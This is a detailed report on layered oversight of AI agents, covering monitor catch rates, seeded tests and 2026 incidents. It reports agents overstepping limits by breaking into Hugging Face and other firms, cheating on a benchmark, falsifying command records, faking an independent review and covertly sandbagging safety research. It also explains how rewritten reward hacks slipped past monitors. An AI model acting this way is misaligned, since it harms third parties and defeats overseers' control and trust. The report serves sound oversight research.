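An evaluator placed inside a developer can see things that no outside test reveals, such as the weaknesses in monitoring that METR found at Anthropic and OpenAI. Reviewing documents requires less access but can still cover unpublished material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses part of an Anthropic risk report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Neither method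 is continuous, so if a developer changes its monitors a month after the evaluator leaves, no outsider will have tested the changed system.

### Who may see, publish, pause and block

The published accounts of the arrangements above mention no outsider with the power to stop a model or an action. A contract with an evaluator should therefore address four rights separately.

An evaluator's right of access covers records, models and staff. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and not much time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Access that depends on goodwill can also end abruptly. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access soon after their joint tests, in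 a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. A contract can prevent this by specifying which records the evaluator receives and how much notice the developer must give before ending access.

The right to publish determines whether anyone else learns what the evaluator saw. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they worry about trade secrets, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). METR's pilot shows that a developer can protect its secrets without a veto over the whole report. The four companies could remove their own non-public information but had no right to approve the publication. They received a draft a week in advance, and METR made small corrections in response to their comments. Some of METR's earlier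 agreements had required it to submit reports for approval.

Pausing means holding an action, or suspending the agent, until somebody decides. Blocking means refusing the action, or withdrawing the agent, until the developer has fixed the fault. A mistaken pause may delay a customer by a few minutes, while a mistaken block can shut down a working product. It therefore makes sense to let any single evaluator pause an irreversible action, but to require stronger evidence for a block, such as agreement between two sources. Reviewers would spend about 17 hours a month on the 200 harmless pauses calculated above.

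### Making somebody responsible

Involving more organisations adds evidence that the developer doesn't have. An outsider may notice a problem first, as the model-hosting company Hugging Face did when it detected an intrusion. But each organisation may see only part of a failure and assume that another is handling it. In the example, the storage company might see that somebody switched off a lock but not know that it was an AI agent. The developer's monitor might score the task just below its threshold, and an outside evaluator might notice the same pattern in last month's sample and put it in a quarterly report. The agent would then keep deleting backups even though each organisation had done its job.

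A lead evaluator with a duty to respond closes that gap, much as a named person for each escalation does inside the developer. Every flag goes to the lead, whichever organisation raised it, and an irreversible action stays on hold until the lead answers. If the lead decides to do nothing, the evaluator who raised the flag receives the reasons and may publish its disagreement. For the running example, the rights might look like this:

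| | See | Publish | Pause | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors | The request, the command and one source each | No | A single action | No |
| Storage company | Its own records | Incidents on its servers | Deletions on its servers | Deletions on its servers |
| Outside evaluator | All flagged records and a random sample of the rest | Yes, after a week's notice | One type of action, for a day | No |
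| Lead evaluator | Every source and every flag | Reasons for each decision, to the other evaluators | The whole agent | One type of action, until engineers fix the fault |

Withdrawing the agent altogether would remain with the developer's management, or with a government that has the legal power to order it.

Appointing a lead also concentrates authority. In the joint government tests, having leads meant that somebody ran the models and finished the analysis, but it also made the other institutes depend on the leads' tools. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. A developer could similarly appoint one evaluator to lead on cases of destructive actions and another on data leaks, and let each check a sample of the other's closed cases.

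The choice of lead also involves a trade-off between speed and independence. An internal lead can suspend an agent within minutes but answers to the managers responsible for the product. An outside lead is freer to object but may not be on duty when the agent starts deleting files. One solution is to give the developer's own lead the first hour, then pass any open case to the outside evaluator and keep the agent suspended until that evaluator responds. Industry bodies could organise such a rota. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are planning a safety standards body without government oversight. If they control its decisions, a lead that it appoints would still answer to the developers.

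## Measuring whether the chain catches rare failures

People can act on a serious failure only if every step of oversight passes it on, so the catch rate of the whole chain is the product of the rates at each step. The running example has mostly counted two steps, the monitor and the reviewers. In a fuller chain, some tasks also go unmonitored, and an automated second stage discards some flags. The table shows what happens to 1,000 serious failures in such a chain.

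| Step | Share that gets through | Failures left | Failures lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring covers the task | 99.9% | 999 | 1 |
| The monitor flags the failure | 90% | 899 | 100 |
| Later filters keep the flag | 80% | 719 | 180 |
| A reviewer escalates it | 70% | 503 | 216 |

Only about half of the failures reach someone with the authority to act, although no step loses more than 30% of the failures it receives. A developer can use the last column to decide where to spend money. For every 1,000 failures, raising the reviewers' rate from 70% to 80% would bring 72 more to someone who can act, while extending coverage to every task would add less than one.

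Multiplying the rates is correct only if each rate describes the failures that got through the previous step. Reviewers who recognise 70% of the failures in a training exercise may do better or worse on the ones that the filters pass to them. A safer method is a seeded test of the whole chain, in which the developer plants made-up failures among real tasks and records the step at which each missed one was lost. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies report the share of planted flaws that get past both monitors and people. The result needs a margin of error, because a chain that catches 50 of 100 planted failures could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 40% to 60%.

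Coverage figures can mislead because they count tasks rather than failures. If 0.1% of tasks were unmonitored and serious failures were 100 times as common in those tasks as elsewhere, about 9% of serious failures would go unmonitored. Such a concentration is plausible because unusual set-ups are both harder to monitor and more likely to go wrong. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was unmonitored, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company's monitors of written reasoning did not run on the security tests behind one of the July 2026 incidents.

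### Catching a failure in time

The catch rate doesn't measure delay, so a developer should measure that separately. Pistillo and colleagues divide delay into three parts: from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the start of review, and from the start of review to a remedy. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours, so a faster monitor would have made almost no difference.

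Counting the failures caught before a deadline is more useful than averaging the delay, because an average can hide the cases that matter. Suppose the storage company in the example can restore deleted files for 24 hours. If the chain catches half of all failures, and 60% of those reach an engineer within that time, it saves the backups in only 30% of cases.

Delays also grow when many flags arrive at once. At Anthropic, people review about 50 records of internal agents' work a week. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that an incident producing 5,000 flags would take years to clear at that rate, though they accept that staff could work faster in an emergency. A seeded test on a quiet day won't reveal these delays, so the developer could plant several hundred failures within an hour and measure how long the last one waits for review.

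### What a perfect test result proves

If the chain's true miss rate is p, its chance of catching n independent planted failures in a row is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate when the chain catches every failure. So 300 tests without a miss give 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than 1%. The same arithmetic gives Gao's minimum number of harmless cases for setting an alarm threshold.

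A single miss raises the number of tests needed for the same 1% bound from 300 to about 470. A chain has to be much better than the bound to have a good chance of passing. One that misses 1% of failures has a 5% chance of getting through 300 tests without a miss, while one that misses 0.1% has a 74% chance.

The developer can't wait for real failures to supply the tests. At ten a month, collecting 300 would take two and a half years, and the developer would never hear of some that the chain missed. Planting failures can provide enough tests, but the planted failures have to resemble real ones and differ from each other. If the 300 tests are 30 scripts with ten variants each, and the chain always catches or misses all ten variants together, they count as only 30 tests and the bound is about 10%.

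Aircraft software engineers ran into these limits decades ago. Civil aircraft are commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this is less extreme than it sounds, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

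Nobody can demonstrate that level of reliability by testing alone. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They also tried extrapolating from how quickly a program improves as engineers fix its bugs. For one program, they estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

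Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what somebody with no prior knowledge should believe after a system has run for a time t without failing. Their formula gives the system an even chance of running for another t without failing. By the same formula, a chain that caught 300 planted failures in a row would have an even chance of catching all of the next 300, but a 95% chance of catching every failure only over about the next 16. Stronger confidence has to come from other evidence, such as long experience with very similar systems.

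Repairs bring diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In test data from a military-style command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which only further testing can rule out. A developer that rewrites the monitor's instructions after every missed failure therefore can't simply combine this month's test results with last month's.

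An AI agent does have one advantage over an aircraft, in that it gets much more use. To show with 95% confidence that the agent in the example fails seriously no more than once in a million tasks, the developer needs 3 million tasks without a serious failure, or about nine days of traffic. The hard part is knowing that none of those tasks failed seriously. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made a similar point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back on their earlier work. They said that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the test set-up, including whether it could reliably tell right results from wrong ones, had become more important. They also denied that their earlier paper had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone could demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

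### When no alarm sounds

A month without alerts puts an upper bound on the number of serious failures only if the developer knows the catch rate. If N tasks produce no alerts and the catch rate is c, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/(N·c). With 10 million tasks and a catch rate of 80%, there could have been up to four serious failures. With a catch rate of 1%, there could have been up to 300, and if the monitor can't detect the failure at all, the lack of alerts gives no bound.

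In March 2026, OpenAI published an account of monitoring its internal coding agents. According to the technology news site IT Brief UK, the company had monitored tens of millions of records over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which is reserved for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims.

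If "tens of millions" means 30 million and the monitor would catch 80% of scheming, the absence of top-level alerts makes more than four cases unlikely. If the monitor would catch only 1%, there could have been 300. The catch rate for scheming is especially hard to measure, because a scheming model would try to look innocent and researchers have few confirmed examples to test with. The lack of alerts is therefore good evidence against frequent, clumsy sabotage, but much weaker evidence against careful sabotage.

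OpenAI offered one check on what its monitor misses, a comparison with interactions that employees reported separately. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor had flagged all of those interactions, as well as others that might have gone unnoticed.

### Comparing two lists

With two independent lists of known cases, a developer can estimate how many cases are on neither. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second. If the monitors find A cases, staff find B, and S cases are on both lists, the estimated total is A × B / S. This is because the monitors' share of the staff's cases, S/B, should equal their share of all cases.

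Suppose the monitors found 40 real cases and staff reported ten, all of which the monitors had also found. The estimated total is 40 × 10 / 10, or 40, so the monitors appear to have missed nothing. If the monitors had found only five of those ten, the estimate would be 40 × 10 / 5, or 80. The monitors and staff together would have found 45 cases, leaving an estimated 35 that nobody had found.

Ten staff reports are too few for a firm conclusion, even if the lists are independent. Catching ten out of ten is compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%, so the true total could be as high as 54.

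The lists are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose there were 100 cases, 40 obvious and 60 subtle. The monitors catch all the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones, while staff notice ten of the obvious ones. The overlap is again perfect and the estimate is still 40, but the monitors have missed 60 cases. The lists would look the same if there were 600 subtle cases. This is the problem of varying difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described for pairs of programs. It makes the estimate too low whenever the cases that one list misses are also hard for the other.

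A better second list comes from people who find failures in a different way. Customers who lose their backups may discover the loss when they need the files, even if the deletion looked harmless in the agent's log. Their complaints would be slow and incomplete, but less biased towards failures that are easy for the monitor to detect.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends estimating misses by reviewing a sample of unflagged cases. This works for common misbehaviour, but a random sample will rarely include failures as rare as those in the example. A reviewer reading 2,000 records a month would find one of the monitor's two monthly misses about once in 200 years. Sampling only the riskiest tasks helps. If both misses are among the 100,000 tasks that involve something irreversible, a reviewer who reads 2,000 records a month from those tasks alone would find one about every two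 years. The developer would still need a team of reviewers, or a much narrower definition of risk, to get a useful estimate.

### What developers publish about their own chains

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, makes the same objection to OpenAI's comparison with staff reports, which shows little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Anthropic plants synthetic attacks, which are records written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. The paper criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag these attacks but not how many of those flags pass the later filters and reach a person. In the table at the start of this section, that would mean publishing the 90% but not the 80% or the 70%.

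GovAI recommends that companies do five things:

1. Report the share of model output that they monitor, for each type of deployment.
2. Report the share of synthetic attacks that the system sends to human review.
3. Report the share of those that reviewers escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make the synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they stand for.

Multiplying the first three figures gives the chain's catch rate, provided that the synthetic attacks enter at the beginning and the coverage figure is weighted towards risky activity. The fifth determines whether the result is informative outside the test.

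Later disclosures include some of these numbers. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 internal records a week on its most-used platform, and that people review about 50 of them. The automated steps before review therefore discard about 1,999 of every 2,000 flags. Most of these are presumably false alarms or trivial, but a filter that strict could easily discard more real failures than the monitor misses. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic has reported monitor catch rates above 80%, but it acknowledges that it has not extensively tested the steps in which models summarise the flagged records and people review them. It also sometimes changes its filters without checking how many attacks still reach review.

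OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to training runs and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools. It lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Outside researchers have tested some companies' monitors, but in November 2026 Pistillo and colleagues wrote that nobody had published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic says reviews almost always take place within a week of the agent's work. That may be soon enough to correct an experiment but too late to save a customer's backups.

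Publishing better figures carries some risk, since details of what a monitor misses could help an attacker or end up in a future model's training data. This risk is a stronger reason to withhold the failed test cases than to withhold the overall share of test cases that reached a reviewer.

### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

All these methods count failures that have happened or that somebody has planted. Another approach is to extrapolate from near misses in a small test to a large deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* for models that gave dangerous information or chose harmful actions.

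A model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request that produces a safe answer today may have a small chance of producing a harmful one tomorrow. Jones and colleagues call that chance the request's elicitation probability, p. In a large deployment, much of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest values, and these follow a pattern. The method has three steps:

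1. Estimate p for each request in a test set, by sampling many answers or calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer directly.
2. Take the ten highest values, convert each to a score of −log(−log p), and plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare such a value is in the test set.
3. Fit a straight line and extend it to the size of the deployment.

A simplified case with two points shows what the line implies. Suppose the top request in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the top request in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, and the method assumes it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in requests. The top request in 10,000 would then have a p of about 0.2%, and the top one in 100,000 about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 requests with one answer each would almost certainly find no failures.

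To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86% when they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error across settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

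The forecasts depend on the test requests coming from the same distribution as the real ones. A new group of customers, or an attacker who adapts to the model, breaks that assumption. Each forecast also rests on only ten values, which chance can easily distort, and Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from 10,000 test tasks to the example's 10 million would reach that limit. If the developer had to run each test task 100 times to estimate p, it would have to run the agent a million times.

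A newer technique reduces the number of runs needed. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces harmful answers more often. They sample from this version and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. If the altered version is 1,000 times as likely to give an answer, each appearance of that answer counts as one thousandth. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

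Angell and colleagues also showed that checking a single answer per request can be misleading. When they took only the most likely answer from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Rewording a request without trying to trick the model could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a developer needs to test many wordings of the same task.

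Both techniques need a reliable way of recognising a harmful answer. If the true rate is one in 10,000 and the automated judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the estimate will be about 11 times too high. When the model is working as an agent, the judge would have to recognise a wrongly deleted backup, which is the same task the monitor has. The forecasts also cover only how often a model misbehaves, so the developer still needs seeded tests to measure how often the chain would catch it.

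### Failures nobody thought to plant

A seeded test measures the catch rate only for failures that someone imagined, and an agent with access to a company's files can do harm in ways that nobody anticipated. Other fields that use seeded tests have an easier task because their testers have a fairly good list of what to look for. American airport screeners look for projected images of weapons, and, as Pistillo and colleagues describe, clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the testers know but the staff don't.

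Suppose the chain catches 90% of the kinds of failure the developer has planted and 20% of other kinds. If 30% of real failures are of other kinds, the true catch rate is 69%. Planting more failures of the same kinds would make the 90% estimate more precise but no closer to 69%.

Results also depend on how hard the planted failures are to spot. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic tested its training monitors on known reward hacks, where a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. The monitors reliably detected about 90% of them. When a model repeatedly rewrote the detected hacks, reading the monitors' reasoning between attempts, about 40% fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers that test unrealistically hard because a model in training would not normally see the monitors' reasoning. The detection rate in a real deployment probably lies between the two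 results, and a developer should report both.

People and models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. Pistillo and colleagues warn that seeded tests plausibly overstate detection for this reason. For example, reviewers who learn that planted records arrive on Tuesdays will read more carefully that day. An agent that recognises a staged task may behave well, leaving the monitor nothing to catch. Testers therefore often write the bad behaviour into the record themselves. This guarantees that the record contains a failure, but its style may reveal that it was planted.

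The developer can get some evidence of how the monitor would handle unforeseen failures by leaving some known kinds of failure out of its tuning. If the developer has examples of ten kinds, it can tune the monitor on nine, test it on the tenth and repeat this for each kind. It can also ask people who have never seen the monitor's instructions to write the tests. When a new kind of failure is discovered in real use, engineers can run the record and several variants through the existing chain before they fix anything. Over a few years, those results would show how well the chain catches new kinds of failure, but only those that somebody eventually noticed.

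## What recent failures show about layered oversight

In 2026, AI agents failed in several ways that nobody had thought to plant as tests. Most of the documented cases happened during cyber evaluations, which measure how well a model can hack by giving it targets on a practice network. Testers usually switch off the safeguards that customers get to see everything the model can do, so the main protection for outsiders is the barrier between the practice network and the internet. In these cases the barrier failed, was left open by mistake or had never existed.

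### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves were among those 198.

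OpenAI had several layers of safeguards. Network controls were supposed to keep the agents offline and isolated from one another. A security tool monitored the research systems for signs of intrusion, on-call staff investigated its alerts, and more senior staff handled declared incidents. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not cover these tests.

The following dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

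| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the board |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security tool raised an alert | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
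| 5 July | A second alert followed the failure of an internal server | Staff found that agents had taken control of the server, and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion. OpenAI did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
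| 19 July | OpenAI's security tool raised a third alert, about activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies compared findings, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July |

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble about eight weeks before the company linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. They knew by 5 July that agents had taken over an internal server. The company made that link on 20 July, nine days after the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems.

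The first public statement left this order unclear. OpenAI's alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and it concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems that had contributed nothing to the break-in. In the summary in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, OpenAI's security team discovered the anomalous activity, Hugging Face detected and stopped it on its own systems, and the two teams then connected. OpenAI credited Hugging Face with detecting and containing the agent, but a reader could easily assume that both companies had noticed the same attack at about the same time.

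Hugging Face caught the intrusion with an anomaly detector that uses a language model to sort security signals. The detector identified the agents from several signals combined, none of which was enough alone. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the forum user skybrian quotes the company's later estimate that the agents spent about two and a half days inside. Much of that time fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the alert was delayed in this case.

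At OpenAI, three warnings reached staff before the break-in but did not get to the people who could act on them. A better monitor would only have sent a fourth warning to the same staff. The responders identified the message board on 27 June, yet the leaders dealing with the failed server eight days later did not know the board existed. In the running example, an engineer might see the agent switch off a lock in May, a reviewer might close a flag about another lock in June, and a manager might restore one customer's files in July without hearing about either incident.

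OpenAI now expects on-call teams to pause the activity by default if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious flag is false. It is also building a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers. Speed matters because in the five and a half hours between the alert on 19 July and the first attempts to stop the tests, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets.

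OpenAI also says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after it had learned what the failure looked like and improved its detection of that kind of behaviour. The claim is therefore much weaker evidence about the next unfamiliar incident than about a repeat of this one. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had stopped the test.

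### What outside investigators could check

Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee under contract to METR investigated what the agents had done, spending six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

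OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI shared 1,196 selected by a simpler search for use of the board. To see what was still missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

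This is a version of the two-list comparison from the previous section and has a similar blind spot, since an agent that communicated only by other routes would be on neither list. METR found some communication by other routes and judged it to be a small minority.

The records were also open to doubt. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of at least one command. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out tampering that left no trace. Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions is therefore valuable, since it comes from machines that OpenAI does not run.

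Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The investigators used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the larger set recorded its work.

The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that took the investigators some time to catch. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. When the investigators had another analysis agent check this description, it suggested that the third might have overstated the problem. METR saw no sign of deliberate lying but was not confident that it would have noticed any.

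METR judged that people could not have done the work by hand in the time available, which explains the use of AI but does not solve the problem of using a model that was itself under investigation. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, the arrangement would score no more than 1 out of 3 for separate components. Hugging Face had analysed its own logs with GLM-5.2, an openly available model from a different developer, after the safeguards on commercial models blocked the work. Running even a sample of OpenAI's transcripts through an unrelated model would have shown whether the two models' analyses agreed.

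The investigation was also narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal start as 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The seven agreed questions covered the models, their instructions, their actions and their reasoning, but not how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how its staff had responded. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where its report notes otherwise. The outside investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but the account of the missed warnings in May, June and July comes from OpenAI alone.

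### One contractor, several developers

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 evaluation runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems, the earliest in April.

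All three incidents involved practice environments from Irregular, the security contractor. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Nobody tested the connection before the runs or watched the logs live, and neither company read the records thoroughly afterwards. The earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected anything.

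One outside layer did work. After Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software, PyPI's automatic security systems removed it in about an hour, though by then it had run on 15 real systems. But Anthropic learned of the incident only through its own search in July. A developer can't rely on being told about such incidents, because whoever removes a harmful file may not know whose agent put it there.

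Six of the 141,006 runs were involved, or about one in 23,500, which is too rare for random sampling to be much use. Anthropic instead used an AI agent to search the whole set, but left out some transcripts by mistake. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found the missing transcripts and, among them, a fourth incident from January that had gone unnoticed for at least six months.

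Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity. This is only modestly reassuring, because a search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

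Other developers had used the same contractor, Irregular. In early August, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving a Meta model internet access, which the model used to break into another company's systems. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Irregular's reply that this was the "exact same" problem Anthropic had disclosed. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that a third developer, OpenAI, also had an incident in Irregular's tests, separate from the one at Hugging Face.

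Google was the fourth. In a collection of such cases, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes how Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran. Google knew in July but confirmed it only in September, when the Wall Street Journal asked. Google said the model had done no harm and had stopped once it identified the systems as real.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name that turned out to match a real web domain, and a few models attacked the real company. This can't be the whole explanation, since Anthropic's first three incidents involved three different scenarios. Only one of those had the matching name, but all three had an open connection.

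The developers all hired the same contractor as their outside evaluator, so they were all exposed to the same mistake. This was a correlated failure, even though giving each developer an outside evaluator looks like federated oversight. The developers could have prevented it with a simple script that tried to load a public web page from the test machine before each run and cancelled the run if the page loaded.

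Irregular also explained why watching the logs had not helped. A model in a hacking test is supposed to attack things, so ordinary security monitors flag most of its legitimate work. The incidents were also rare, occurring in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and usually began hundreds of steps into a run. Anomaly detectors have the same difficulty when dangerous behaviour looks normal. Anthropic's wider search avoided much of this problem by looking first for contact with outside addresses, which a sealed test should never produce, rather than for attacks.

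Anthropic later tested its newer monitors on the three incidents from its first search. The safeguards on a released model would have blocked all three, and the monitor from Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two. Another set of monitors, which read the chain of thought afterward, missed the PyPI incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

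Anthropic's staff had made a similar error. In July they described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, partly because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. They later found that clearer evidence that the environment was real barely changed what Mythos 5 did until the evidence was unambiguous. They wrote that they should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on its statements alone. Because the same text had misled both people and monitors, having both read it gave less protection than two independent layers would have.

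### Internet access on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access for its own cyber tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also notes, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Its case therefore involved no setup error. The tests ran from 25 to 28 July, days after OpenAI's announcement. Willison quotes the institute's finding that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts. Most involved Claude Mythos 5 and a few involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute knew of no resulting harm.

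That is about one instance for every six attempts, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 at Irregular. The figures aren't directly comparable because the institute counted any unsanctioned action, while Irregular counted only serious incidents. Even so, the gap suggests that a failure rate measured in one test environment may be a poor guide to the rate in another.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. An outsider noticed and warned the others in the project's public discussion. The agent then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the code, so anyone who only counted approvals would have included the agent's own. The institute published its account on 4 August, a week after the tests ended.

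### Failures without a break-in

In three other cases, no agent entered anybody's systems and the evidence of failure was much less obvious.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks with different stated purposes. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the stated purpose was to make AI more capable, and about 10% when it was to make AI safer. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and it is unclear how long it went unnoticed.

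A monitor reading one record at a time would struggle here, because the model failed on most items under either description and a deliberate failure can look just like an honest one. Only comparing results under the two descriptions reveals the pattern, and that takes a lot of data. OpenAI would need roughly 490 independent items of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 16% to 10%. A developer could run such comparisons routinely, but somebody first has to suspect which two groups of tasks to compare, as the people using the model did at OpenAI.

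*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone tracking only the first figure would have seen a great improvement. A monitor that relied on the model to mention its shortcuts could have caught at best about 89% of them before the change and 64% after it.

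Adding the penalty as a safeguard weakened a later layer by damaging the evidence that layer needed. Google itself found the problem and cites it as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In the running example, a developer that trained its agent to stop writing about disabled locks might see fewer flags while the agent kept disabling locks.

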